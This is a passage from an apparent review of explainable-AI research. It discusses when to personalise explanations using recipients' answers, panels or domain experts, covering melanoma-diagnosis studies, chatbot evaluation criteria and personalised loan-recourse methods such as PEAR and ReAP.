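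The preferred explanation depended on the situation. After a refused loan, people preferred to read what would have led to approval, or how they differed from a successful applicant. For a late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete list, and after a worrying diagnosis, so did a comparison with a healthier person. People in the same situation therefore agreed to some extent, as a panel requires, but a designer cannot assume that a panel's answers about film recommendations will hold for loans.

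People in the same survey also asked for opposite things. Of the 77 who wrote about comparisons, 14 disliked being compared with other people, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. Both groups cared enough to mention this unprompted, but averaging their answers would suggest that people hardly care. Age, gender and education had only weak and often indirect links with people's preferences, much as Nimmo and colleagues would have expected.

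Opposed wishes are common outside explanations too. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed descriptions of how an AI should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the descriptions, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. These percentages probably understate how far people agree, since answers averaged 40 words and few people would list everything they cared about. The contradictions between answers are better evidence of disagreement. Some respondents wanted the AI to behave like a human and others rejected this. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, including cited sources, expert opinion and even unpopular views. If a panel voted for "truthful" explanations, the designer would still have to decide which of these meanings to follow.

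### Matching explanations to what a person knows

A recipient's answers can also show what they have yet to learn. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses answers this way to teach people how an image classifier makes its decisions. It shows each learner images chosen to suit them from the classifier's training data, with the influential part of each image highlighted.

The learner first labels some images. From these labels, the program estimates how far the person uses each of the concepts on which the classifier relies, such as colour or shape, as a number between 0 and 1. These numbers let it simulate the learner. It then looks for the images with the highest value of

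g(y | x) − g(y | x, e),

where g is the simulated learner's confidence in the classifier's answer y, x is the image, and e is the explanation. A high value means that seeing the classifier's reasons would make the learner doubt its answer. Rong and colleagues chose this measure because research on learning suggests that people learn most from correcting mistakes they were confident about.

To test whether the match mattered, they made a set of images with four classes that differed in colour and shape, and simulated two learners, one that used only colour and one that used only shape. The colour learner learned to predict the classifier's answers well from examples chosen for it, but did badly with examples chosen for the shape learner. This resembles the comparison between a person's own profile and a stranger's, but both simulated learners followed the same theory of expertise as the system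 choosing their examples. The result confirms that the method works if people learn as the theory assumes.

The experiment with 100 real people tested I-CEE against a rival method that treats all learners alike, rather than repeating this comparison. Before the lesson, participants studied images from four similar classes under only two labels, to make them think like a simulated learner who could not tell all four apart. Everyone in the I-CEE group then saw examples chosen for that learner. With road signs, the I-CEE group predicted the classifier's answers 11.5% better than the other group (p = 0.007). With birds, there was no significant difference overall. The improvement with road signs therefore came from a good guess about a whole group, not from an explanation fitted to each person.

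The two simulated learners illustrate a difficulty with asking people what they want. Someone who notices only colour will name colour when asked which features matter. A system that follows their wishes will then emphasize colour, although they need to learn about shape. Their answers are still the right data to collect, but the designer has to treat them as evidence of a gap in what they notice.

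### How many answers a recipient must give

A recipient's answers reflect their own preferences, but also noise such as careless clicks and passing moods. Averaging the answers of a large panel removes most of this noise, but the result describes the average person, who may differ from the recipient. Statisticians have a standard way to weigh these two sources of error against each other.

Suppose a designer wants to know how prominently to show the price, and each person has a true preference on a scale from −1 to 1. Let T be the variance of these true preferences across people, and S the variance of one person's answers around their own true preference. If the noise in each answer is independent, the average of n answers from the recipient has an expected squared error of S/n. A large panel's average has an expected squared error of T, because that is how far people typically are from the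 average. The recipient is the better source when

S/n < T, or n > S/T.

With the invented values T = 0.04 and S = 0.36, the recipient's error equals the panel's at 9 answers. At 10 answers, the recipient's error is 0.036, below the panel's 0.040.

A designer who has both sources can combine them:

estimate = w × recipient's average + (1 − w) × panel's average, where w = n / (n + S/T).

This choice of w gives the smallest expected error of any such blend, S × T / (S + nT). With 10 answers, that error is about 0.019, roughly half the error of either source alone.

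| Answers from the recipient | Recipient's error | Panel's error | Weight on the recipient | Blend's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.53 | 0.019 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.77 | 0.009 |

*All values follow from the invented T and S.*

The same arithmetic shows how much the dispute over personal characteristics matters. Suppose age and personality explained 11% of the variation in preferences, the share that Nimmo and colleagues found for test scores. Adjusting the panel's average for these traits would reduce its error from 0.040 to about 0.036. With these invented numbers, a single answer from the recipient would reduce the error by as much.

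A small panel is less accurate than a large one because more noise remains in its average. Ten members who each give ten answers have an error of about 0.048, which lowers the recipient's break-even point to eight answers. One stranger who gives ten answers has an error of 0.116. These figures suggest that the average profile in Munduku and Negre's experiment should have done better than a stranger's, but it didn't. This may be due to chance, or readers may benefit only when the order is almost exactly the one they prefer. In the second case, even a very large panel would be little help in ordering sentences.

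T also depends on what the designer asks. Most people who know English would probably agree that "masterpiece" matters in a film review, so T should be small and a panel should do well. People seem to disagree much more about the order of sentences and the use of comparisons. This may be why a panel's choice of words helped people judge film reviews while an average order did not noticeably help readers of event recommendations, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

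To find the break-even point, a designer has to estimate S and T separately. If each panel member answers only once, the designer can estimate only their sum, because a disagreement between two people could reflect either different preferences or a careless click. The designer can separate the two by asking some members the same question again on another day. Half the average squared difference between a person's two answers is an estimate of S, and subtracting it from the variance of single answers gives an estimate of T.

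More answers reduce noise but not bias. If a recipient consistently misjudges their own preference by 0.2, that adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error however often they answer. In the invented example, that recipient would never become a better source than an unbiased panel. If everyone is biased in the same way, the panel's average is off by the same amount. The break-even point then doesn't change, but the designer gets a biased estimate from either source.

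### Starting with the panel and correcting it

The blend uses the panel's average as a reasonable starting point and gives more weight to the recipient's own answers as they accumulate. Suppose the panel's average preference for showing the price is 0.5. A new recipient who hasn't answered any questions yet gets an explanation based on 0.5. If their first ten answers average 0, the estimate falls to 0.24, and if the next 20 also average 0, it falls to 0.12. One careless click has little effect because the first answer has a weight of only 0.1.

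Insurers have a similar problem when they set a premium for a customer with a short claims history. Hans Bühlmann published a solution of this form in 1967.

A system that learns from marked words could use the same idea. The designer would first train a belief prediction model on the panel's answers, then adjust its weights to fit each recipient's answers, with a penalty for moving away from the panel's weights. The penalty would keep the model close to the panel's until the recipient had given many answers. In the rule-ranking method of Greco and colleagues, many sets of weights can reproduce a user's ranking, so the program could choose the set closest to a panel's average. Both ideas would need testing with real users.

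*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that, roughly speaking, first learned from many simulated users which aspects of its behaviour affect people's preferences, then learned from each real user what they preferred on each aspect. Participants compared its responses with non-personalized ones in 40 everyday situations and preferred the personalized response 62% of the time, against the 50% expected if they had no preference. The researchers concluded that learning from a population can identify what people care about but cannot fully determine what any individual wants.

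When people fall into opposing camps, as they did over comparisons with others, a blend starts from an average that lies between the camps, so the first explanation suits neither. A single direct question, such as "do you mind being compared with other people?", may then help more than ten indirect ones, because it lets the system start from the average of the recipient's own camp. Suppose the invented example has two equally large camps whose averages are 0.36 apart. The variance within each camp is then only about 0.008, and a recipient would have to give 48 answers to become a better source than their camp's average.

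A blend would give people with little time a usable explanation, which they would not get if everything depended on their own answers. But they would also keep any biases the panel had, since they would never correct them. A designer can reduce this problem by looking at other recipients' corrections. If most of those corrections move the price up, the panel's average is probably too low, and raising it would help the people who never answer, as long as they resemble those who do.

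## Asking domain experts

Recipients and panels can only supply knowledge they already have. This hardly matters for film reviews, because almost anyone can tell praise from complaint, but it matters for a suspicious mole. Lines that radiate from the edge of a mole suggest melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if they cover only part of the edge, but a harmless mole if they run all the way round. If an AI diagnosed melanoma because of lines around the whole edge, a dermatologist would notice that the reason was bad. A panel of patients might well call the lines relevant, which would make the bad reason look sound.

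### Why explanations need task knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make the general argument. They distinguish three things a person may want to know: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. Methods like LIME compute an explanation from the model alone. Once the case and the model are fixed, the explanation is therefore statistically independent of the true answer, and it cannot offer any clue to the truth beyond the model's own answer. (This assumes that the model's answer already makes the best use of everything the model has learned.)

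Their example is an alien who has to sort articles by topic but knows no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but cannot tell whether the connection makes sense. A person who knows the word can compare the model's reason with their own knowledge, and a mismatch suggests an error.

How much an expert can add depends on the task. In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as sorting articles by topic, people's judgements define the right answer. In discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't reliably know the answer. Judging film reviews is close to emulation, so a panel of ordinary readers had the knowledge it needed. Experts should be most useful in discovery tasks, as long as they know more than the recipients.

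In an experiment with 242 people, Chen and colleagues tested how task knowledge affects how people use explanations. Participants judged whether eight imaginary people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each person's age and education, an AI's prediction and the feature the AI had supposedly relied on. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which made it hard to apply knowledge of incomes. These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real feature names.

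A further comparison used the 70 participants who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. When the AI predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, or a low one for an older person with little schooling, these participants agreed 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% of the time if it highlighted age (p = 0.017). The predictions were the same, so the explanation that highlighted age must have made some people doubt them. This effect was much smaller than that of the prediction itself, as agreement fell to 25% or less when the AI predicted the opposite of what participants expected. The experiment measured agreement and not accuracy, because the people whose incomes the AI predicted were invented.

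Expert input could give recipients some of the knowledge they lack. If a dermatologist has marked a sign as irrelevant and the explanation greys it out, a patient learns that the AI used a reason a specialist would reject. Lai and colleagues proposed expert input but did not test it. The income experiment didn't test it either, because participants had to rely on their own knowledge.

Experts can also reject a valid reason. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of fakery. The word was a real clue, at least in that collection, because the fake reviews came from people paid to write about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would call a city's name irrelevant, and a hotel manager asked for input might well have greyed it out. Recipients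 would then have learned to distrust one of the model's better reasons.

### Melanoma explanations based on dermatologists' reasons

Medicine has the most detailed test of explanations built from experts' reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 14 dermatologists to explain the diagnoses of 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis, which a biopsy had confirmed. They picked the signs that supported it, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, from a fixed list and outlined where each sign appeared.

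In the film-review system, human input only changed how the explanation looked. Here it changed the model itself. The researchers trained a neural network to detect the signs on the list, and the program diagnosed melanoma if the network found at least two signs of it. During training, the network received a penalty of

L = L(signs) + 10 × L(places).

The first term measures how badly it identified the signs. The second measures how far the regions it relied on differed from the ones the dermatologists had outlined. For each sign it is

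1 − 2AH / (A + H),

where A is a map of the regions that influenced the network and H is the dermatologists' outline. The term is zero when the two match exactly.

This approach eases the conflict between relevance and faithfulness because the signs it displays are familiar to dermatologists and also determine the diagnosis. The network relied much less than a standard network on the surrounding skin, where rulers and surgical markings can mislead a model, and it was about as accurate (81% against 80%). Chanda and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a network trained to reason like a dermatologist may miss patterns that dermatologists have never noticed.

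The researchers then tested the system on 116 clinicians. The clinicians first diagnosed images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles. It rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis (p < 0.0001). Adding the explanation had these effects:

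| Measure | Effect of adding the explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | From 72.3% to 73.2%, not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Confidence in one's own diagnosis | Up 12% on average (p < 0.0001) |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis | Up 18% on average (p < 0.0001) |
| Agreement with the AI | From 77.1% to 79.5% (p = 0.009) |
| Over-reliance | From 63.0% to 67.9%, not significant (p = 0.13) |

The explanations made clinicians more confident and more trusting without clearly making them more accurate. Over-reliance was already high, and the explanations did not reduce it. The clinicians all saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the images a second time.

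Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the AI more when its reasons overlapped with their own. When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.09 (p = 0.01). It was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more, with clinicians rating their trust at 7.6 out of 10 when they shared the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. In the last phase, clinicians also saw how certain the AI was, but their average trust was practically the same for its certain and uncertain diagnoses. Matching an expert's reasons therefore seems to do little to earn trust, and clinicians' trust was a poor guide to when the AI's diagnoses warranted it.

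A follow-up study did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose the same 16 images twice, first with the AI's diagnosis alone, then with its explanations as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or by less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

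Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. The AI was more accurate this time, and participants did not have to rate their confidence and trust after every image. The system also showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier one showed every sign it detected. If this last change explains the result, it would support selective explanations, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes. Participants again saw the explanations last.

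The follow-up tracked participants' eyes to estimate their effort. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Some increase was likely anyway, because the explanations put more on the screen.

The new network also predicted the diagnosis and the signs separately, so that it could learn from images no dermatologist had annotated. This saved experts' time, but the signs it displayed no longer determined the diagnosis, which had been part of what made the first system's explanations faithful.

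Both studies tested experts' reasons on other clinicians, as is natural for a diagnostic tool. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer and examined how they tailored explanations to dermatologists. Eight used written explanations based on concepts that dermatologists know. The melanoma experiments cannot show whether such explanations would help a patient.

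### When experts disagree

A designer who asks one expert may get reasons that another expert would not give. Chanda and colleagues took the signs that clinicians chose when working alone and compared them between pairs of clinicians for the same image. They used the same overlap score, from 0 to 1, that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used for marked words. The average over 5,165 pairs was 0.28, and the median was close to zero. The AI's overlap with the clinicians was similar to that average, at 0.27.

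Part of this disagreement came from different diagnoses, since a clinician who sees a melanoma will choose different signs from one who sees a harmless mole. Clinicians working alone were right about two-thirds of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two of them would give the same diagnosis for about 55% of images. If pairs who disagreed on the diagnosis had no signs in common, the average overlap among pairs who agreed would be about 0.5. This rough estimate suggests that clinicians who reach the same diagnosis still give noticeably different reasons.

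One expert's labelling habit can also affect a whole system's explanations. One of the 14 dermatologists labelled most of the harmless moles "melanoma simulator", a sign on the list meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. The researchers kept every sign that any dermatologist selected, so the others could not outvote this choice. "Melanoma simulator" became the AI's most common explanation for harmless moles, and many of the clinicians who later used the system disagreed with it. Chanda and colleagues think this may explain why overlap did not increase trust for those moles.

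A majority vote would have caught this habit only if enough experts had judged each image, and experts have little time. One dermatologist annotated all 3,611 images, while the other 13 annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. Assuming two minutes per image, the first dermatologist would have needed about 120 hours. Having all 14 annotate the same small set of images first would have shown how far they agreed.

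Experts also tire of the work. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teaching staff. The experts, experienced educators from the university's teaching centre, reported fatigue with repetitive tasks and worried about putting their knowledge into training data. When the team could not get enough examples from them, it created more from existing ones, a technique called data augmentation. The experts took part because they trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. A company hiring outside experts may not be able to count on those motives.

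### What experts misjudge about novices

Knowing a subject well can make it harder to judge what other people find difficult. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), the psychologist Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with more expertise predicted worse because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this bias did not help them much. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate expertise might be better judges. For explanations of loan decisions, this could mean asking a trainee or recently qualified loan officer what to spell out, and a senior one whether the explanation is correct.

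Explanations that use experts' concepts may also favour recipients who already know those concepts. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience using a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin, gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2, p = 0.03). Those who rarely used one had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. The follow-up found no such relationship, but it measured experience by years of practice, not by how often people used a dermatoscope. If some doctors struggle with these terms, patients will probably struggle more.

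Experts may also leave out facts that other readers need. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied explanations from a system that uses logical rules to draw conclusions, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. A complete explanation listed every reasoning step, and three simplifying rules could each remove one kind of information. The researchers showed different versions to 123 crowdworkers and five industry experts with a background in the field, using scenarios about maritime patrols and weather prediction.

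People generally preferred the more complex explanations, although they did not want the lowest-level logical steps. They cared more about whether the causes fitted together than about how many there were. The experts did not need background facts, such as the locations of ports or the boundaries of fishing zones, while the crowdworkers' views on these facts varied by person and scenario. If the five experts had chosen the content for everyone, they might have removed a boundary that a newcomer needed to understand why the fishing was illegal. Five people are too few to represent a profession, but it is plausible that experts would leave out facts that newcomers need.

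### What experts and lay people ask for

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared domain experts with lay people, but they studied chatbots' advice rather than explanations of a model's decisions. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three requests, such as a question about what to eat with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three chatbots' answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

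The experts' criteria often contained facts that the request did not mention. One dietitian wanted breakfast cereals to have less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar. Lay people asked for clear lists of ingredients, plain language and suggestions they could afford. Szymanski and colleagues describe this as the difference between *what* information an answer should give and *how* it should present it.

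Their counts tell a less tidy story. This table gives the average number of criteria of four kinds that each person wrote about nutrition:

| Kind of criterion | Dietitians, before seeing answers | Dietitians, after | Lay people, before | Lay people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
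| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Lay people never mentioned whether a diet was safe, which is a strong argument for asking a dietitian. The dietitians wrote nothing about presentation at first, but after seeing some answers they produced more criteria about ease of understanding than the lay people did. One of them added "Don't provide the term glycemic index" (a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar). Dietitians and teachers explain things to lay people for a living, so they may be less prone to the curse of expertise than experts such as radiologists, who mostly report to other doctors.

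Seeing the answers also led all groups to write criteria about features the answers already had, much as participants in the income experiment by Ghai and colleagues commented on the features in the chart. A designer could therefore ask experts for relevant reasons before showing them a draft explanation, and then ask what a newcomer would not understand in it.

The experts contradicted each other here too. One teacher wanted a chatbot's explanation of quadratic equations to leave out what the discriminant does, while another wanted it to cover the discriminant's implications. The discriminant is the part of the formula that shows how many solutions an equation has. Both teachers knew the mathematics but disagreed about how much a student should hear at once, which depends on the recipient as much as on the subject.

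### Domain experts and AI experts

An expert in AI explanations may know nothing about skin cancer or lending. Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 specialists, nearly all of them researchers, who were recruited for their knowledge of explainable AI. Their answers therefore do not show what a loan officer or dermatologist would want.

The ratings show where the builders of explanations may misjudge users. When the goal was to find out what a system can do, specialists rated compactness 4.00 out of 5 and users rated it 3.12. For help with a decision, specialists rated interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions, 4.29 and users rated it 3.81. For learning about a subject, users cared more than specialists did that an explanation was consistent with what users already knew (3.72 against 3.03). The two groups differed significantly in how they ranked the qualities overall (p = 0.002),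 but the samples were too small to rely much on any single gap. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that gives a suitable explanation straight away to one they have to question.

The melanoma project shows how domain experts can correct AI experts' habits. Image explanations often lay a rainbow-coloured map over the picture, a format that AI developers originally used to find faults in their models. The dermatologists advising the project objected that such maps obscured their view of the lesion, so the system outlined the important regions in white instead.

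Domain experts may know little about AI. In the chatbot project, Szymanski and colleagues found that the educators' limited knowledge of AI made it hard for them to write criteria for evaluating it. A dermatologist may likewise know which signs indicate melanoma without knowing how an AI could go wrong. This matters most when an explanation is meant to reveal abnormal reasons, because a domain expert can recognize that a ruler is medically irrelevant but may need an AI expert to point out that a network may have used it anyway.

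People who know about AI can also misjudge explanations. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. Both groups placed unwarranted trust in numbers, though for different reasons. A designer who tests explanations only on colleagues may therefore miss both the mistakes that colleagues make and those that only lay people make.

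### Dividing the work between experts and recipients

One way to address the experts' biases is to let experts decide which reasons are relevant and let recipients decide how the explanation presents them. For example, a dermatologist would make sure an explanation mentions the lines at the edge of a mole, and the patient would choose whether it uses a technical term, a plain description or a picture.

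Szymanski and colleagues recommend something similar for evaluating chatbots. In their staged approach, experts write detailed criteria before seeing any answers and, if they have time, review the answers later. Lay people contribute criteria about clarity and use. This recommendation is based on interviews with 20 people. The dietitians' later criteria show that experts can help with presentation too.

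Other studies each support one half of the division. Munduku and Negre's experiment on sentence order suggests that recipients' input can improve an explanation even when they have no say over its content. People could also steer the style of PONTE's texts without changing the facts, but they did so only while playing assigned roles. On the experts' side, the second melanoma study found that dermatologists' reasons could slightly improve other dermatologists' decisions.

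None of these experiments had domain experts choose the reasons and lay recipients choose the presentation of the same explanation. A fair test would need four groups of lay recipients. Two would see reasons chosen by experts, and two would see reasons chosen by a panel. In each pair, one group would get a standard presentation, and members of the other would adjust it to suit themselves. The researchers would then measure recipients' over-reliance and test their understanding, as well as measuring confidence and trust.

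The division would also be hard to keep strict. Leaving out "glycemic index" makes an answer easier to read, but it also removes information. An expert can't decide whether to include a fishing boundary by considering relevance alone, because the choice depends on what the reader already knows. Recipients also know things about relevance that experts don't. Some of the lay people in the nutrition interviews asked for suggestions within their budget, and a dietitian can't tell what someone can afford without asking. Likewise, a loan officer who doesn't ask has to guess how hard it would be for an applicant to earn more.

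## When the right explanation depends on one person's circumstances

People who are refused a loan usually want to know why, and what would get their next application approved. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner who wants a loan to renovate. The bank might tell him that he would have got it with $10,000 more income a year, or with a mortgage that ran for 20 years instead of 10. Researchers call such advice recourse, and it is the clearest example of an explanation meant to show people what they could change to get a different decision from a model.

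The model determines which changes would alter its decision, but the applicant's file may contain little about which ones the applicant can manage. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes an applicant who is told to cut monthly spending when the money is going on medical bills for a recent illness. Nobody could guess this from the profile, so somebody has to say how hard each change would be for the applicant.

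Suppose that clearing a debt or changing jobs would each be enough to get a loan, and that two applicants find them hard to different degrees:

| Effort needed | Clearing the debt | Changing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 2 | 9 |
| Applicant B | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 |

A lender that goes by the averages tells both to clear the debt. This is the lowest-cost plan for A, but it costs B 8 when another plan would cost 4. De Toni and colleagues define regret as the cost of the recommended plan to a person minus the cost of that person's lowest-cost plan, so regret is 0 for A and 4 for B. When costs differ this much between people, asking the applicant becomes the better choice under the break-even rule after only a few answers.

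One question is enough to choose between two options. But real loan models use many features, and a plan can combine several changes of different sizes, so nobody could compare every possible plan.

### One set of costs for everybody

Many recourse methods ask nobody. They look for an approved profile as close as possible to the applicant's present one, often using the distance

Σ |x′(i) − x(i)| / range(i),

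where x(i) is the present value of feature i, x′(i) is the value the plan requires, and the range is the gap between the feature's highest and lowest values. This makes a move across a tenth of the income range as hard as a move across a tenth of the range of loan amounts. Multiplying each term by a weight can correct this, if somebody supplies the weights.

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, proposed asking experts. An expert would struggle to put a number on the difficulty of raising one's income, but can easily say that it is harder than changing the number of one's bank accounts. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into numbers:

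p(i, j) = e^β(i) / (e^β(i) + e^β(j)).

Here p(i, j) is the probability that an expert calls feature i harder to change than feature j, and β(i) and β(j) are the costs of changing each feature. If three-quarters of experts say that changing jobs is harder than clearing a debt, the cost of changing jobs must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

*Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) proves that ranking features by how hard they are to change is not enough to identify the easiest set of changes for a person. Suppose changing jobs is harder than clearing a debt, which is harder than borrowing less. If their difficulty scores are 9, 6 and 4, changing jobs is easier than doing the other two together. If the scores are 9, 3 and 2, changing jobs is harder, although the ranking is the same.

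The model can mislead when people's circumstances differ. If half of all applicants are like A and half are like B, they will judge the job harder in half of their comparisons, so p is 0.5 and the two costs are equal. The model therefore represents a disagreement between people as two changes that are about equally hard for everybody, even though A and B each find one much harder than the other.

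In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, a program drew the probability for each pair of features at random instead of using comparisons from experts. They mainly aimed to summarize what a model requires of different groups so that officials could check it for bias before using it, and their user studies tested this use. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) suggested getting comparisons from financial advisers but also used made-up ones. It is therefore still an open question whether loan officers or advisers know how hard different changes are for their customers.

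### Learning one applicant's costs from choices

De Toni and colleagues ask the applicant instead. Their method, PEAR, starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the costs that applicants might have. It shows the applicant two to four complete plans, each of which would reverse the decision, and asks which one they would choose. Bayes' rule then updates the distribution:

P(costs | choices) ∝ P(choices | costs) × P(costs).

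The program assigns higher probability to costs that would make the applicant's choice sensible. Its next question starts from the situation the applicant would be in after the first step of the chosen plan, so it also learns about the costs of later steps. After the last question, it searches for the plan with the lowest estimated cost.

The program chooses which plans to show based on how well the applicant could do by picking from them. Suppose borrowing less is a third way to get the loan and would cost either applicant 6, and the program assigns equal probability to the applicant being like A or like B.

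| Plans shown | A would pick | B would pick | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the debt, borrow less | Debt (2) | Borrow less (6) | 4 |
| Clear the debt, change jobs | Debt (2) | Job (4) | 3 |
| Change jobs, borrow less | Borrow less (6) | Job (4) | 5 |

Changing jobs has the highest average cost of the three, so a program that showed the two plans with the lowest averages would leave it out. PEAR would include it, because the pair with the lowest expected cost is the debt plan and the job plan. De Toni and colleagues call this measure the expected utility of selection. Sets that score well on it tend to contain plans that suit different kinds of people, so PEAR can learn a lot about someone from their choice. Checking every possible set would take too long, so PEAR adds one plan at a time, much as SP-LIME does with reviews.

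PEAR can also allow for careless answers by assuming that the applicant picks a plan of cost C with a probability proportional to e^(−λC), where a small λ means many mistakes. For two plans, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to one person's choices instead of a crowd's. With λ = 0.5, B would pick the job over the debt 88% of the time and A would do so 3% of the time, so an applicant who picks the job is 97% likely to be like B.

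De Toni and colleagues report that after ten questions, PEAR's plans had costs at least 50% lower than plans based on shared costs. That figure covers only the avoidable part of the cost, which they measured on a scale from 0 for the applicant's ideal plan to 1 for the shared-cost plan. PEAR scored between 0.09 and 0.45, depending on the data, the number of plans shown and the noise in the answers. For A and B, where 4 of the 10 units are avoidable, the same improvement would cut the total cost by 22 to 36%.

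PEAR's plans also had lower total costs in the experiments. With noisy answers, their costs were 49% lower on census data and 38% lower on credit data than those of plans from FARE, the search method PEAR builds on. FARE used the same average costs for every applicant. For applicants far from approval, PEAR's costs were 31% and 18% lower. Another method that used shared costs came within about 5% of PEAR's average costs, but it found a working plan for only 78% of applicants in the census data and 57% in the credit data, compared with 100% and 89% for PEAR.

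All these applicants were simulated. A program drew their costs from a mixture of six bell curves, and PEAR's prior has the same form, so PEAR started with a good estimate of what applicants are like. A lender without that information would start with a worse estimate.

### Ruling out possible costs

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, do without a prior. Their method, ReAP, begins with every cost function of the form

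cost = (x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀),

where x₀ describes the applicant now and x describes them after the plan. The matrix A holds the difficulty of each change and the way changes interact. Whenever the applicant prefers one plan to another, the program discards the matrices that would have made the preferred plan clearly dearer.

In a simplified version, suppose clearing the debt and changing jobs could each take anywhere from 0 to 10 units of effort, so that the possible pairs of values fill a square. When B prefers to change jobs, this rules out the half of the square in which changing jobs takes more effort. The program might then offer B a choice between changing jobs and clearing half the debt. If clearing half the debt takes half the effort of clearing all of it, and B finds the two options equally hard, only a thin strip of the square remains. B's answers don't determine whether the two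 values are 8 and 4 or 4 and 2, but the easiest plan is the same in either case.

To choose a question, ReAP finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the remaining set of matrices, then looks for two plans whose dividing line passes close to that centre, so that either answer will remove a large part of the set. After the last question, it can use the centre as its best estimate, or protect the applicant from an unexpectedly high cost by choosing the plan whose worst possible cost is lowest.

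When answers contradict each other, there may be no matrix that fits them all, just as the rule-ranking method may have no solution. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the program ignore a fixed share of the answers, but the leading optimization software could not handle the resulting calculation.

With five questions, ReAP's step-by-step plans took 4 to 32% less effort on four datasets than those of FACE, a method that uses the same distance for everybody. These applicants were also simulated. Nguyen and colleagues then compared ReAP with their own version of PEAR, giving each method ten questions. ReAP's plans took about 16% less effort on credit data and about the same effort on census data. But in this comparison every simulated applicant had the same true cost function, which made all features equally hard to change. The comparison therefore tested how the methods cope with a wrong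 assumption about the function's form, and could not test how well they discover differences between people.

| Method | Source of the costs | Questions | Saving over shared costs | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | Experts, in principle | Comparisons of features, no set number | None, as it is a shared model | None for the costs |
| PEAR | The applicant | Up to 10 | 38–49% against FARE, less for applicants far from approval | Simulated applicants |
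| ReAP | The applicant | 5 | 4–32% against FACE | Simulated applicants |

### Asking real people

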